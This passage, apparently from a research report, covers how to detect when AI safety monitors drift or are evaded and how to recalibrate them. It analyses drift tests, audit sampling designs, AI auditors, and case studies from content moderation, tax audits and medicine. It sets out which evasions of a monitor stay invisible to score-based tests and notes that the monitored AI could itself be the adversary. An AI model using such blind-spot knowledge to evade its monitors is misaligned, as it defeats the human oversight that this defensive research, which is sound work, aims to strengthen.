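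Random audits of low-scoring outputs are the most direct way to find what the monitor misses, and they supply new examples for retraining, but they are slow. If auditors read 200 random outputs from the low band every day, they would find a bad one about every seven weeks before the evasion and about every eight days after it. A developer would need several finds to be confident that something had changed.

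### How much drift is adversarial?

One might object that developers should focus their audits on ordinary changes in traffic, because most drift has nothing to do with adversaries. The tests in the previous section partly support this, since false-positive rates often doubled when nobody was trying to evade the monitor. Strong monitors can also be hard to evade, as the many failed attempts to defeat Anthropic's final system showed.

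On the other hand, Dalvi and colleagues found that ordinary drift did little harm to a spam filter. They trained filters on one collection of mail and tested them on another, where they did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection. The researchers tested only one pair of collections and ignored the difference in the share of spam between them.

None of these studies measures what share of drift is adversarial. Perdomo and colleagues come closest. They take a table of applications from an earlier survey of drift and mark those where predictions affect the data. Fraud detection is one, but so are recommendations, which change what people buy without anyone trying to deceive the system. The table also doesn't count how often drift occurs. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting drift that a model causes in a data stream, but such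 drift needn't be adversarial either.

The adversary could also be the monitored AI system. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

Even a small amount of adversarial drift can do a lot of damage. In the running example, 500 bad outputs out of a million moved from the high band to the low one, and the detection rate fell from 60% to 10%. If 500 good outputs had instead moved from the low band to the high one, the queue would have grown to 2,099 outputs, slightly more than the auditors can read. They would still have found about 570 of the 600 bad outputs in the high band.

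## Can drift be noticed before any audit results arrive?

Audit results can take days, but a developer has the monitor's scores immediately and can compare them with older ones. Such tests can detect a large change in traffic within a few dozen outputs. They are much worse at detecting a change confined to bad outputs, which are a tiny share of traffic. An alarm also doesn't show whether the scores are still calibrated.

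### Comparing new scores with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores, such as a fixed reference sample and a sliding window of the latest 100 outputs. For every possible score, the analyst calculates the share of each set at or below it. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 90% of reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.3. Each new output replaces the oldest one in the window, and the analyst recalculates the statistic.

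Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) instead. The analyst divides the scores into groups and adds up, over all groups,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

By convention, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses criticism that these cutoffs ignore the sample size and the number of groups. With ten equal groups, a large reference sample and a window of 100 outputs, the index averages about 0.09 by chance alone. With a million outputs, even an index far below 0.1 can be clear evidence of change.

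Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings, so it can find changes that leave the scores as they were. The analyst rates the similarity of two outputs from 0 to 1, with closer embeddings rated higher, and calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If both samples come from the same source, pairs across the samples are about as similar as pairs within them, and the result is close to zero. The analyst repeatedly shuffles items between the two samples and recalculates the result to see how large a value chance could produce.

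*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on simulated shifts in handwritten digits and small photographs. KS tests on a classifier's own output probabilities did best overall. They detected 47% of shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. With 1,000 new images, they detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten.

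### Repeated tests and false alarms

False alarms add up over repeated tests. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every day on fresh data, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulates a standard confidence bound that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed within that limit when the bound was checked at one preset sample size, but soon exceeded it when the bound was rechecked as data accumulated. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks solves this, but makes real changes slower to detect.

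A betting test allows continuous checks without this loss of control. The analyst imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that scores have risen. After each output, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + stake × (score − reference mean),

where the gambler sets the stake before seeing the score. If the mean hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1 and the game is fair. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 1/α to at most α. An alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however often the analyst looks. As *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains, Ville thought of this as gambler's ruin: someone who starts with one unit is unlikely to win a casino's entire capital. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) relates it to Markov's inequality, which gives the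 same bound for a single time chosen in advance.

If scores have risen, a gambler who chooses sensible stakes sees their wealth grow exponentially. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses a rule that sets the stakes automatically and guarantees a minimum wealth. For payoffs between −1 and 1 that average 0.2, this minimum passes 20 units after about 2,100 observations, so the alarm comes by then. The 1/α threshold is often stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how an analyst who will test only for a known period can sometimes lower the threshold and detect changes sooner.

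### A trial on four safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a sliding-window KS detector on four classifiers that score prompts for harm. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models that Leong fine-tuned, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The five kinds of shift were paraphrases of harmful prompts, harmful prompts in mixed language, harmful passages inside long texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with attack suffixes.

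Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. A detection counted only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. The detector succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. The other 106 failed because of false alarms, and every shifted stream set off an alarm at some point. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

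| Mean delay in prompts | Paraphrase | Mixed language | Long text | Jailbreaks | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Suffixes gave the slowest detection for DeBERTa but the fastest for Llama Guard 3, so a developer can't assume that delays measured on one monitor apply to another.

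The test was easy because the reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted ones were harmful, as if the base rate had jumped from zero to nearly 100%. The long-text shift was an accidental exception. Leong's software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, which cut the harmful passages from 200 of the 300 texts. The detector still raised alarms, in response to the harmless text that remained.

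The false-alarm rate per 500-prompt stream ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. At those rates, the running example's million outputs a day would fill 2,000 such streams and produce 40 to 190 false alarms. When Leong gave DeBERTa prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

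Leong also tried a betting test and MMD on smaller sets of runs. The betting test caught all 120 shifts, but when both methods had the same 500 reference scores, it took 35.7 prompts on average, compared with 27.5 for KS. Its false-alarm guarantee also holds only when the reference mean is known exactly. In simulations of 500-prompt streams, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the known mean and up to 4.5% when Leong estimated the mean from 500 scores. The rate would be higher on a longer stream, because a fixed error in the mean has the same effect on the gambler's wealth as a small permanent drift. MMD detected all 120 shifts in the first full window. Its false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10%, but these estimates used only 30 windows per classifier.

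### Changes among rare bad outputs

Shifts are harder to detect when shifted prompts are mixed into normal traffic. In Leong's simulation, KS detected at least 80% of shifts only once shifted prompts made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share, but only after about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic was about 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in the other. Even a 4% share is 40 times the running example's base rate.

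The high band in the running example holds 0.16% of traffic, so 85% of windows of 100 outputs contain no high-band output. If bad outputs became ten times more common, about half the windows would still contain no high-band output. The next table shows how four changes from earlier sections would appear over a full day, and roughly how many outputs detecting them would take. The KS figures are for a single test at the 5% level with a very large reference sample. The betting figures are for a gambler who bets only on whether each output gets flagged, happens to choose the best stake, and raises an alarm on reaching 20 units.

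| Change | KS statistic | PSI | Outputs needed, KS | Outputs needed, betting on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.0079 | 0.008 | 30,000 | 600 |
| False-positive rate rises 15-fold | 0.0140 | 0.032 | 9,400 | 140 |
| Offenders evade, detection falls from 60% to 10% | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 7.4 million | 34,000 |
| 9,000 new bad outputs that score like good ones | 0 | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

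In one of Leong's comparisons, the alarm threshold for the KS statistic was 0.187, more than ten times the largest value in the table. Every PSI is also well below 0.1, so a developer who followed the lenders' convention would conclude that nothing substantial had changed, even with 15,000 false alarms a day. But with a million outputs in each sample, the three-band PSI would exceed 0.000012 by chance only 5% of the time.

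The flag test is much quicker because it ignores the 99.8% of outputs that carry almost no information about these changes. The betting adds little, and a simple daily count of flags would also reveal the first three changes. Neither method would help detect the last one.

### Harmless drift sets off alarms too

In the earlier example of a high band that grows overnight from 1,599 outputs to 3,000, the right score depends on the cause. If only the base rate has risen, 67% of the band is now bad. If users are sending more of the same mix of high-scoring traffic, 37.5% is still bad and the old score is still right. If all the extra outputs are harmless, 20% is bad. A developer therefore can't use a test based on the flag count to decide whether to raise, lower or keep the score.

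An alarm can also correctly detect a shift that does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because people had written the sixes at slightly different angles. Their check found that this did not harm the classifier. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow drifts in class shares, only one of which seriously raised a classifier's error rate. A betting test for any departure from stable data behaved similarly in both. They recommend testing the error rate itself and raising an alarm when it has clearly risen by more than a chosen tolerance, but this requires labels.

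Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the labels with predictions in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors, use old labelled data to choose a cutoff for "high error", and raise an alarm if the share of new cases above the cutoff rises significantly. On four data sets, including house prices and credit applications, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. Even so, after simulated shifts, it was usually right about at least three quarters of the cases it marked as high-error, and it found 40% to 90% of all high-error cases.

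The method controls false alarms only if the error model does not start wrongly marking a larger share of traffic as high-error. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in their tests. For a monitor, a new product that brought in harmless but unfamiliar text could cause a larger violation. An attack that neither the monitor nor the error model recognized would raise no alarm.

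### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, try to estimate the new error rate directly. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has two steps:

1. On old labelled data, find the confidence level that makes the share of cases below it equal to the error rate. If the classifier is wrong 8% of the time, choose the level that 8% of cases fall below.
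2. On new data, use the share of cases below that level as the estimated error rate.

On natural variants of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the estimates for one network were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the best rival methods. They were less accurate when the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups. On one dataset of living things, the average error was 4.2 points with familiar subgroups and 11.4 with new ones. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the average error was 7.1 points. The running example's monitor makes 1,399 mistakes in a million outputs, an error rate of 0.14%, so an estimate that could be off by several percentage points would be useless.

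Evasion could also push the estimate in the wrong direction. The monitor's least certain decisions are in the high band, which shrinks by 31% when offenders evade the monitor. The method would therefore estimate about 31% fewer mistakes, even though false alarms and misses together would have risen from 1,399 to 1,899 a day.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such failures in general. Old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine accuracy on the new data only under an assumption that fixes how likely each new case is to have each label. Covariate shift and label shift are both such assumptions, but they can imply different error rates for the same data, so a method that is right under one can be wrong under the other.

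### Reusing old labels, and how it failed

If covariate shift holds, a developer can reuse old audit labels by giving more weight to outputs that resemble the new traffic. The correct weight is the density ratio, or how common that kind of output is now divided by how common it was before. If creative writing grew from 5% to 20% of traffic, each old piece of creative writing would get a weight of 4. Text doesn't divide neatly into kinds, so developers train a classifier to distinguish old embeddings from new ones and use its odds as the ratio.

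Leong used such weights, all kept between 0.1 and 10, to repair prediction sets after an alarm. A prediction set lists the labels that remain plausible for a prompt, which can be "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of prompts have their true label in their set.

Reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred examples, a rule could easily separate old from new perfectly. Every old example then seemed completely unlike the new traffic and got the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights have almost the same effect as no weights. When Leong switched to paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard 3's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. Reweighting worked for DeBERTa, raising its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%.

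The rule can separate two sets of data even when there is no real shift between them. When Leong randomly split unshifted data for Text-Moderation, the rule told the two halves apart with 94% accuracy on the examples used to fit it, but did little better than chance on other examples.

Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most. On the jailbreak shift, this raised coverage by 33 percentage points to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3, and by 20.5 points to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 directions, coverage collapsed again for both models. Leong did not measure whether the reduction restored coverage on the other shifts. The new weights were so uneven that Llama Guard 3's 300 calibration examples were equivalent to only about 20 equally weighted ones.

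Even the successful cases don't show that a monitor's calibration would recover. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful, so the data did not isolate covariate shift. Leong also did not measure how often the sets contained both labels. A set with both labels always includes the right answer, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to audit.

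## Which outputs should be audited to learn whether the scores still hold?

A developer needs new audits because scores can't show how many bad outputs a monitor misses, and old labels may no longer apply. Auditors usually read only flagged outputs, which in the running example leaves 99.8% of traffic without labels. Auditing a few hundred random unflagged outputs a day would let the developer estimate the true base rate within weeks. It would reduce the number of bad outputs that auditors now catch by less than 1%.

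### When only flagged outputs get labels

The selective labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing it in machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. Doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already seem ill, so a study of those patients alone can give a wrong estimate of a diagnostic method's accuracy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing and content moderation among the other fields with selective labels. Banks face a harder version, because they learn whether a suspect payment was fraudulent only if they let it through.

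Suppose auditors read only the high band, and offenders evade the monitor as in the earlier example. Only 9.1% of the high band is now bad, so a developer who fitted a new calibration intercept to these audits would divide the odds of every score by six. That would be right for the high band, but it would give the other two bands the same misleadingly low scores as the odds correction did. More audits of the high band would make the developer more confident in the wrong intercept.

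How auditors choose which outputs to read affects which estimates can be trusted. According to *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), if the choice depends only on recorded features, calibration estimates from the labelled cases are still sound, but estimates of discrimination (how well the scores separate bad cases from good ones) can be wrong. If the choice also depends on something unrecorded, calibration estimates can be wrong too. For example, suppose auditors also read middle-band outputs that users have complained about, and a quarter of these are bad. A developer who didn't account for the role of complaints in the selection would raise the middle band's score from 1.5% to 25%.

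In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the data include every relevant factor. One reason is that reweighting can't recover a kind of case that is never labeled. They suggest using experts' consistent decisions to fill some of the gaps. For a monitor, this might mean treating all very low-scoring outputs as good, which would hide any that had evaded the monitor.

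### Random audits with known probabilities

The remedy is to give every output some chance of an audit and record that chance. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics, then weights each finding by the inverse of its probability:

estimated number of bad outputs = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of an audit), over all audited outputs that turn out bad.

A bad output with a 1-in-75 chance of an audit adds 75 to the total if auditors draw it and nothing if they don't, so on average it adds 1. The total is therefore, on average, equal to the number of bad outputs, however poor the monitor's scores are. Dividing it by the number of all outputs gives an estimate of the base rate.

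Uniform sampling gives every output the same chance of being audited. The standard error of the estimated base rate is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the base rate and *n* is the number of audits. Estimating a base rate of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error one tenth as large takes about 100,000 audits, which would use the auditors' entire capacity for 50 days.

Sampling the three score bands at different rates is much cheaper. Under Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, the number of audits in each band is proportional to

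outputs in the band × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is now the share of the band's outputs that are bad. The square root is the standard deviation of the labels, so bands get more audits if they are large or their labels vary a lot. The three products are about 774, 2,448 and 9,890, which add up to 13,112. The standard error of the estimated number of bad outputs is this sum divided by √*n*. A standard error of 100 bad outputs in a million, again a tenth of the true value, therefore takes about 17,200 audits.

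| Score band | Outputs | Audits | Bad outputs found, on average | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,599 | 1,020 | 383 | 1.6 |
| Middle | 20,280 | 3,210 | 47 | 6.3 |
| Low | 978,121 | 12,970 | 1.3 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 17,200 | 431 | |

Three quarters of the audits go to the low band, even though auditors find almost nothing there. The band is so large that a small error in its rate matters more than larger errors in other bands. Without the weights, the estimated base rate would be 2.5% instead of 0.1%, and the estimated detection rate would be 89% instead of 60%.

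The estimate also jumps with each bad output found in the low band. The 12,970 audits there have a 27% chance of finding none, in which case the estimate would be about 900 and the usual formula would wrongly give the low band zero uncertainty. When *n* audits find nothing bad, it is safer to assume that the rate could be as high as 3/*n*, which here allows for about 226 bad outputs.

Auditors' mistakes also matter most in the low band. If auditors wrongly called 1 in 10,000 good outputs bad, they would flag about 1.3 good outputs in that band, which would add nearly 100 bad outputs to the estimate. Auditors flag so few outputs in the low band that a second auditor can check every one.

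### How evasion shows up

After the evasion, the low band contains 600 bad outputs instead of 100. Auditors who sample it at random find about one bad output per 1,630 audits instead of one per 9,800, so in 12,970 audits they would find eight on average, up from 1.3. A developer who raised an alarm once auditors had found four bad outputs would have a 96% chance of detecting the evasion and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

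The same audits would also correct the estimate of the base rate. The label-shift formula, which uses only the number of flags, gave an estimate of about 170 bad outputs a day. The weighted audits would give an estimate of 1,000 on average, with a standard error of about 220.

The standard error has doubled because the developer planned the audits around the old rates. Even the best allocation for the new rates would need about 73,000 audits to bring the standard error back to 100. Once the monitor no longer separates good outputs from bad ones, sampling by its scores saves few audits.

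### Choosing the allocation without knowing the rates

Neyman allocation requires the share of bad outputs in each band, which is what the developer is trying to measure. A small pilot could provide estimates, but 100 audits in the low band have a 99% chance of finding nothing bad. If the developer then estimated the share there as zero, Neyman allocation would assign no more audits to the low band, even though it needs the most.

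*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) chooses audits one at a time to avoid this problem. Before each audit, the method draws a plausible standard deviation for every band, using a wider range for bands that have had few audits. It then picks the band where one more audit would reduce the error most under those values. In a test on CivilComments, the method's error stayed within about 8% of what an analyst who knew the true variances could achieve. Methods that treated pilot estimates as exact could do more than ten times worse when the pilots were small. When audits take longer in some bands than in others, Morikawa and colleagues divide each band's share by the square root of its time per audit, so a band whose audits take four times as long gets half as many.

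A simpler option is to give each band audits in proportion to its size. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, found this reliable for measuring the accuracy of image classifiers. Combined with good groupings, it made estimates up to ten times as efficient as uniform sampling, although on one dataset it was no more efficient. In the running example, this option would still take about 77,000 audits because it draws very few from the high and middle bands.

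### Sampling to recalibrate the scores

Correcting the scores requires a different sample from measuring the base rate. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (Tan and Heagerty, 2020) proposes choosing a cutoff score and drawing a fixed share of the sample, such as half, from above it. High-scoring cases are more likely to have the condition, so the sample has a better balance of positive and negative labels.

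Because Tan and Heagerty's design selects cases by score alone, the labelled cases at any given score have the same share of bad outcomes as the rest, so the analyst can fit the calibration line without weights. In one simulation of a condition with 10% prevalence, the true slope was 0.8 and predictions were also too high overall. For an 80% chance of detecting this miscalibration, random sampling needed nearly 1,000 labels and their design needed 200.

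The saving assumes that a straight line describes the new relationship between scores and outcomes, and it depends on positive cases appearing on both sides of the cutoff. If a developer in the running example drew 100 audits from the high band and 100 from the rest, the first group would contain about 38 bad outputs and the second would almost certainly contain none. These audits would improve the high band's score but give almost no information about the slope.

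### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few trusted labels with a prediction for every output. In its basic form,

estimated base rate = average prediction over all traffic + average of (label − prediction) over the audited sample.

The second term corrects the errors in the first. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every prediction by a tunable number. The estimate is right on average for any fixed value of that number, even if the predictions are biased. After the evasion, for example, the monitor's old probabilities would add up to only 812 bad outputs a day, and the correction from a uniform audit sample would add the missing 188 on average.

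The gain depends on how well the predictions track the labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that an analyst needs about half as many labels if predictions explain half of the variation in the labels. The running example's monitor explains about 23%, so the uniform sample would shrink from 100,000 audits to about 77,000. Allocating audits in proportion to band size gives the same saving, because both methods use the same information. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that adding predictions made little difference once they had grouped the sample by those predictions.

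Weak predictions can make estimates less accurate when labels are few. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++, a popular version that chooses its tuning number from the data, beats labels alone only when the correlation between predictions and labels is above a cutoff. For bell-shaped data, the cutoff is 1/√(*n* − 2), or about 0.10 with 100 labels. A developer should not rely on that exact figure, because audit labels are far from bell-shaped. For example, 2,000 uniform audits would contain about two bad outputs.

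The audited sample must also come from the traffic that the developer wants to measure, because last month's corrections can be wrong this month if the relation between outputs and labels has changed. In *Some models are useful, but when?*, Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025) treat the choice between recalibrating and refitting the model as an investment decision. Recalibrating requires only a few labels but has uncertain value, while refitting requires substantial resources but removes the drift. They expect recalibration to do worse than refitting when drift is rapid.

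### Cheap AI auditors

Developers can also have a language model do the audits and correct for its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. It is the earlier flag-rate formula with the AI auditor in place of the monitor. It subtracts the auditor's false-positive rate from the measured rate, then divides the result by the auditor's detection rate minus its false-positive rate. The formula assumes that the auditor has the same error rates on new traffic as on the human-labelled outputs used to measure them.

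When bad outputs are rare, the formula may save no human labour. Suppose an AI auditor detects 90% of bad outputs and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would flag 0.19% of outputs, and about half of those flags would be wrong. People would have to label about 123,000 good outputs to keep uncertainty about the false-positive rate from adding more than a tenth of the base rate to the standard error. Measuring the base rate that precisely without the AI auditor would take only 100,000 labels.

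The same AI auditor is more useful for choosing which outputs people should read. If it labeled all the traffic and the developer used its labels as predictions in prediction-powered inference, the uniform sample would shrink to about 57,000 human audits. If the developer instead used Neyman allocation to divide the human audits between outputs the auditor labeled bad and those it labeled good, about 12,000 would be enough. Neither method requires a separate estimate of the auditor's error rates, although Neyman allocation works best if the developer roughly knows them.

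The correction can fail when an AI auditor misses most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an auditor that caught roughly a fifth of the defects in AI agents that handle transactions. In one batch it reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The numerator of the correction formula was then zero or negative, so the corrected rate was no better than the uncorrected one.

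A judge's error rates on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used AI judges to compare two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With the same judge error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen formula put the first model 33 points behind under one judge (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put the first model ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

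Fiedler shows that an error in shared rates grows as the denominator of the formula shrinks, and recommends reporting the denominator for each model. Here it was only 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. The denominators looked much better on mathematics questions, but the formula still gave a high-confidence estimate of a gap between two almost equally accurate models. A developer who compares misuse before and after a model update would therefore need fresh human labels for the new model.

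### Measuring harmful content on online platforms

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses random audits of this kind every day to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Pinterest samples items with probability roughly proportional to views times a risk score, then weights the results by the inverse of those probabilities. A small constant gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of being sampled. A language model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy, and people check a random subsample.

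Using risk scores to choose the sample raised its share of violations by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation where the risk score gradually lost its accuracy, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the confidence interval became up to 63% wider. Favouring high scores too strongly also widened the interval, because the few low-scoring violations in the sample got very large weights. At the most extreme setting, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at Pinterest's setting.

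Dobi and colleagues keep the platform's violation rates confidential. They correct for the language model's errors only when its false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate, or when its disagreement with human labels is large enough to be mistaken for a real trend. They also find that inconsistent labels and changes in topic, which more labels would not fix, often matter more from day to day than sampling error.

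In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) used a single set of labels to estimate the share of toxic comments in every week of 2022. They collected about 1,150 comments on news stories from each of Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in August 2021, favouring score ranges where labels would be most informative. Five crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and Wu and Resnick used the majority verdicts to calibrate Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit.

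Extending the old labels to new weeks required assuming that one of two things stayed the same, either the calibration curve (the share of comments at each score that are toxic) or, as under label shift, the distribution of scores among toxic and non-toxic comments. The choice affected the results far more than sampling error did, and even reversed the order of Twitter/X and Reddit late in the year. In simulations, a strong classifier gave tolerable estimates under the wrong assumption, but a weak one estimated 98% when the true rate was 33%.

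In May 2022, an unannounced change to Perspective API gave many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick rescored their labelled comments with the new version. Estimates that assumed a stable calibration curve barely moved, while the others dropped sharply. Toxicity probably hadn't changed, so this result favours the first assumption. Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from a later period to see which property held. A safety monitor's developer has more reason to do this, because some of the outputs it scores may be meant to fool it, while commenters on news stories mostly aren't trying to fool Perspective API.

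### Tax audits that raise money and measure evasion

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns to recover money and others to estimate how much tax people fail to report. For the estimate, it randomly selects about 15,000 returns a year from within groups based on income and tax credits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

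The IRS study treated the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and let each method choose 600 returns a year. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice. The "greedy" method always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and used a model to estimate the average underpayment. The study's own method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns by predicted underpayment and draws more often from the riskier groups. Because each return's chance of selection is known, this method can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

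| Method | Money recovered | Bias of estimate | Spread of estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly greedy, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling recovered 95% as much as the greedy method and nearly eliminated the bias. But its estimates varied so much that their typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 31%, compared with 19% for the greedy method and 10% for the mostly greedy one. Averaging over several years should reduce random error but not bias. Henderson and colleagues reject the biased methods partly because US government guidelines have called for statistically valid estimates.

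The mostly greedy method's low error is less reassuring for a monitor than for the IRS, because the method relies on a model to predict the results of unaudited returns, and evading a monitor makes that kind of prediction wrong. Random audits are also far more productive at the IRS than they would be for a monitor. At the IRS they recovered 29% as much as greedy audits. In the running example, 2,000 uniform audits a day would catch two bad outputs, while auditing the 2,000 highest-scoring outputs would catch 606.

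### Dividing 2,000 audits a day

The developer in the running example can keep most of the benefit of both approaches, because reading all 1,599 flagged outputs in the high band leaves 401 audits. Using these on the middle band would catch about six more bad outputs, while drawing 80 at random from the middle band and 321 from the low band would catch about one more.

| Daily plan | Bad outputs caught | Days to a 10% standard error | Days to 12,970 low-band audits |
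|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 606 | Never | Never |
| All flags, remainder at random | 601 | 38 | 40 |
| Neyman allocation | 50 | 9 | 9 |
| Uniform | 2 | 50 | 7 |

The second plan finds five fewer bad outputs a day but gives a sound estimate of the base rate every five or six weeks. That is slow, but evasion would reduce the flags to 1,099 a day, which would free some audits. If the developer moved those audits to the random sample, 12,970 low-band audits would take 18 days instead of 40. The developer would lose this advantage by treating the drop in flags as good news and cutting the number of auditors.

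Moving another 500 audits a day from the high band to the random sample would let about 188 more bad outputs through each day. Auditors would detect evasion about six days sooner, which would stop at most the 500 bad outputs that evasion hides from them on each of those days. Even if the developer could fix the monitor at once, the move would let fewer bad outputs through overall only if offenders found a new way to evade the monitor about every 17 days or more often.

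The calculation changes if the monitor raises more flags than the developer can audit. This would happen at a base rate of 1 in 100, when the monitor raises 6,990 flags a day. The developer would then have no spare audits and would have to reserve some in advance for the random sample. Choosing at random which flagged outputs to read, and recording each output's probability of selection, would also keep the estimate for the high band sound.

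## How does medicine recalibrate its risk models?

Once a developer has trusted labels from new traffic, they have to decide how much of the scoring to change. Medical statisticians have long faced the same choice, because models that predict illness or death go out of date as patients and treatments change. They can adjust one number, adjust two, or refit the whole model. When there are few events, the smaller changes usually work better.

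### How clinical models drift

EuroSCORE estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. EuroSCORE therefore overestimated risk by a factor of 1.4 at the start and 2.7 at the end, but its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

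Predicted risk rose as patients got older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Meanwhile, better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably lowered the risk for any given patient, and may have made surgeons more willing to operate.

The label-shift methods described earlier would have made EuroSCORE's error worse. They assume that a higher average score reflects a higher base rate, so they would have raised every patient's predicted risk while mortality was falling. Knowing which way to correct the scores required records of which patients had died.

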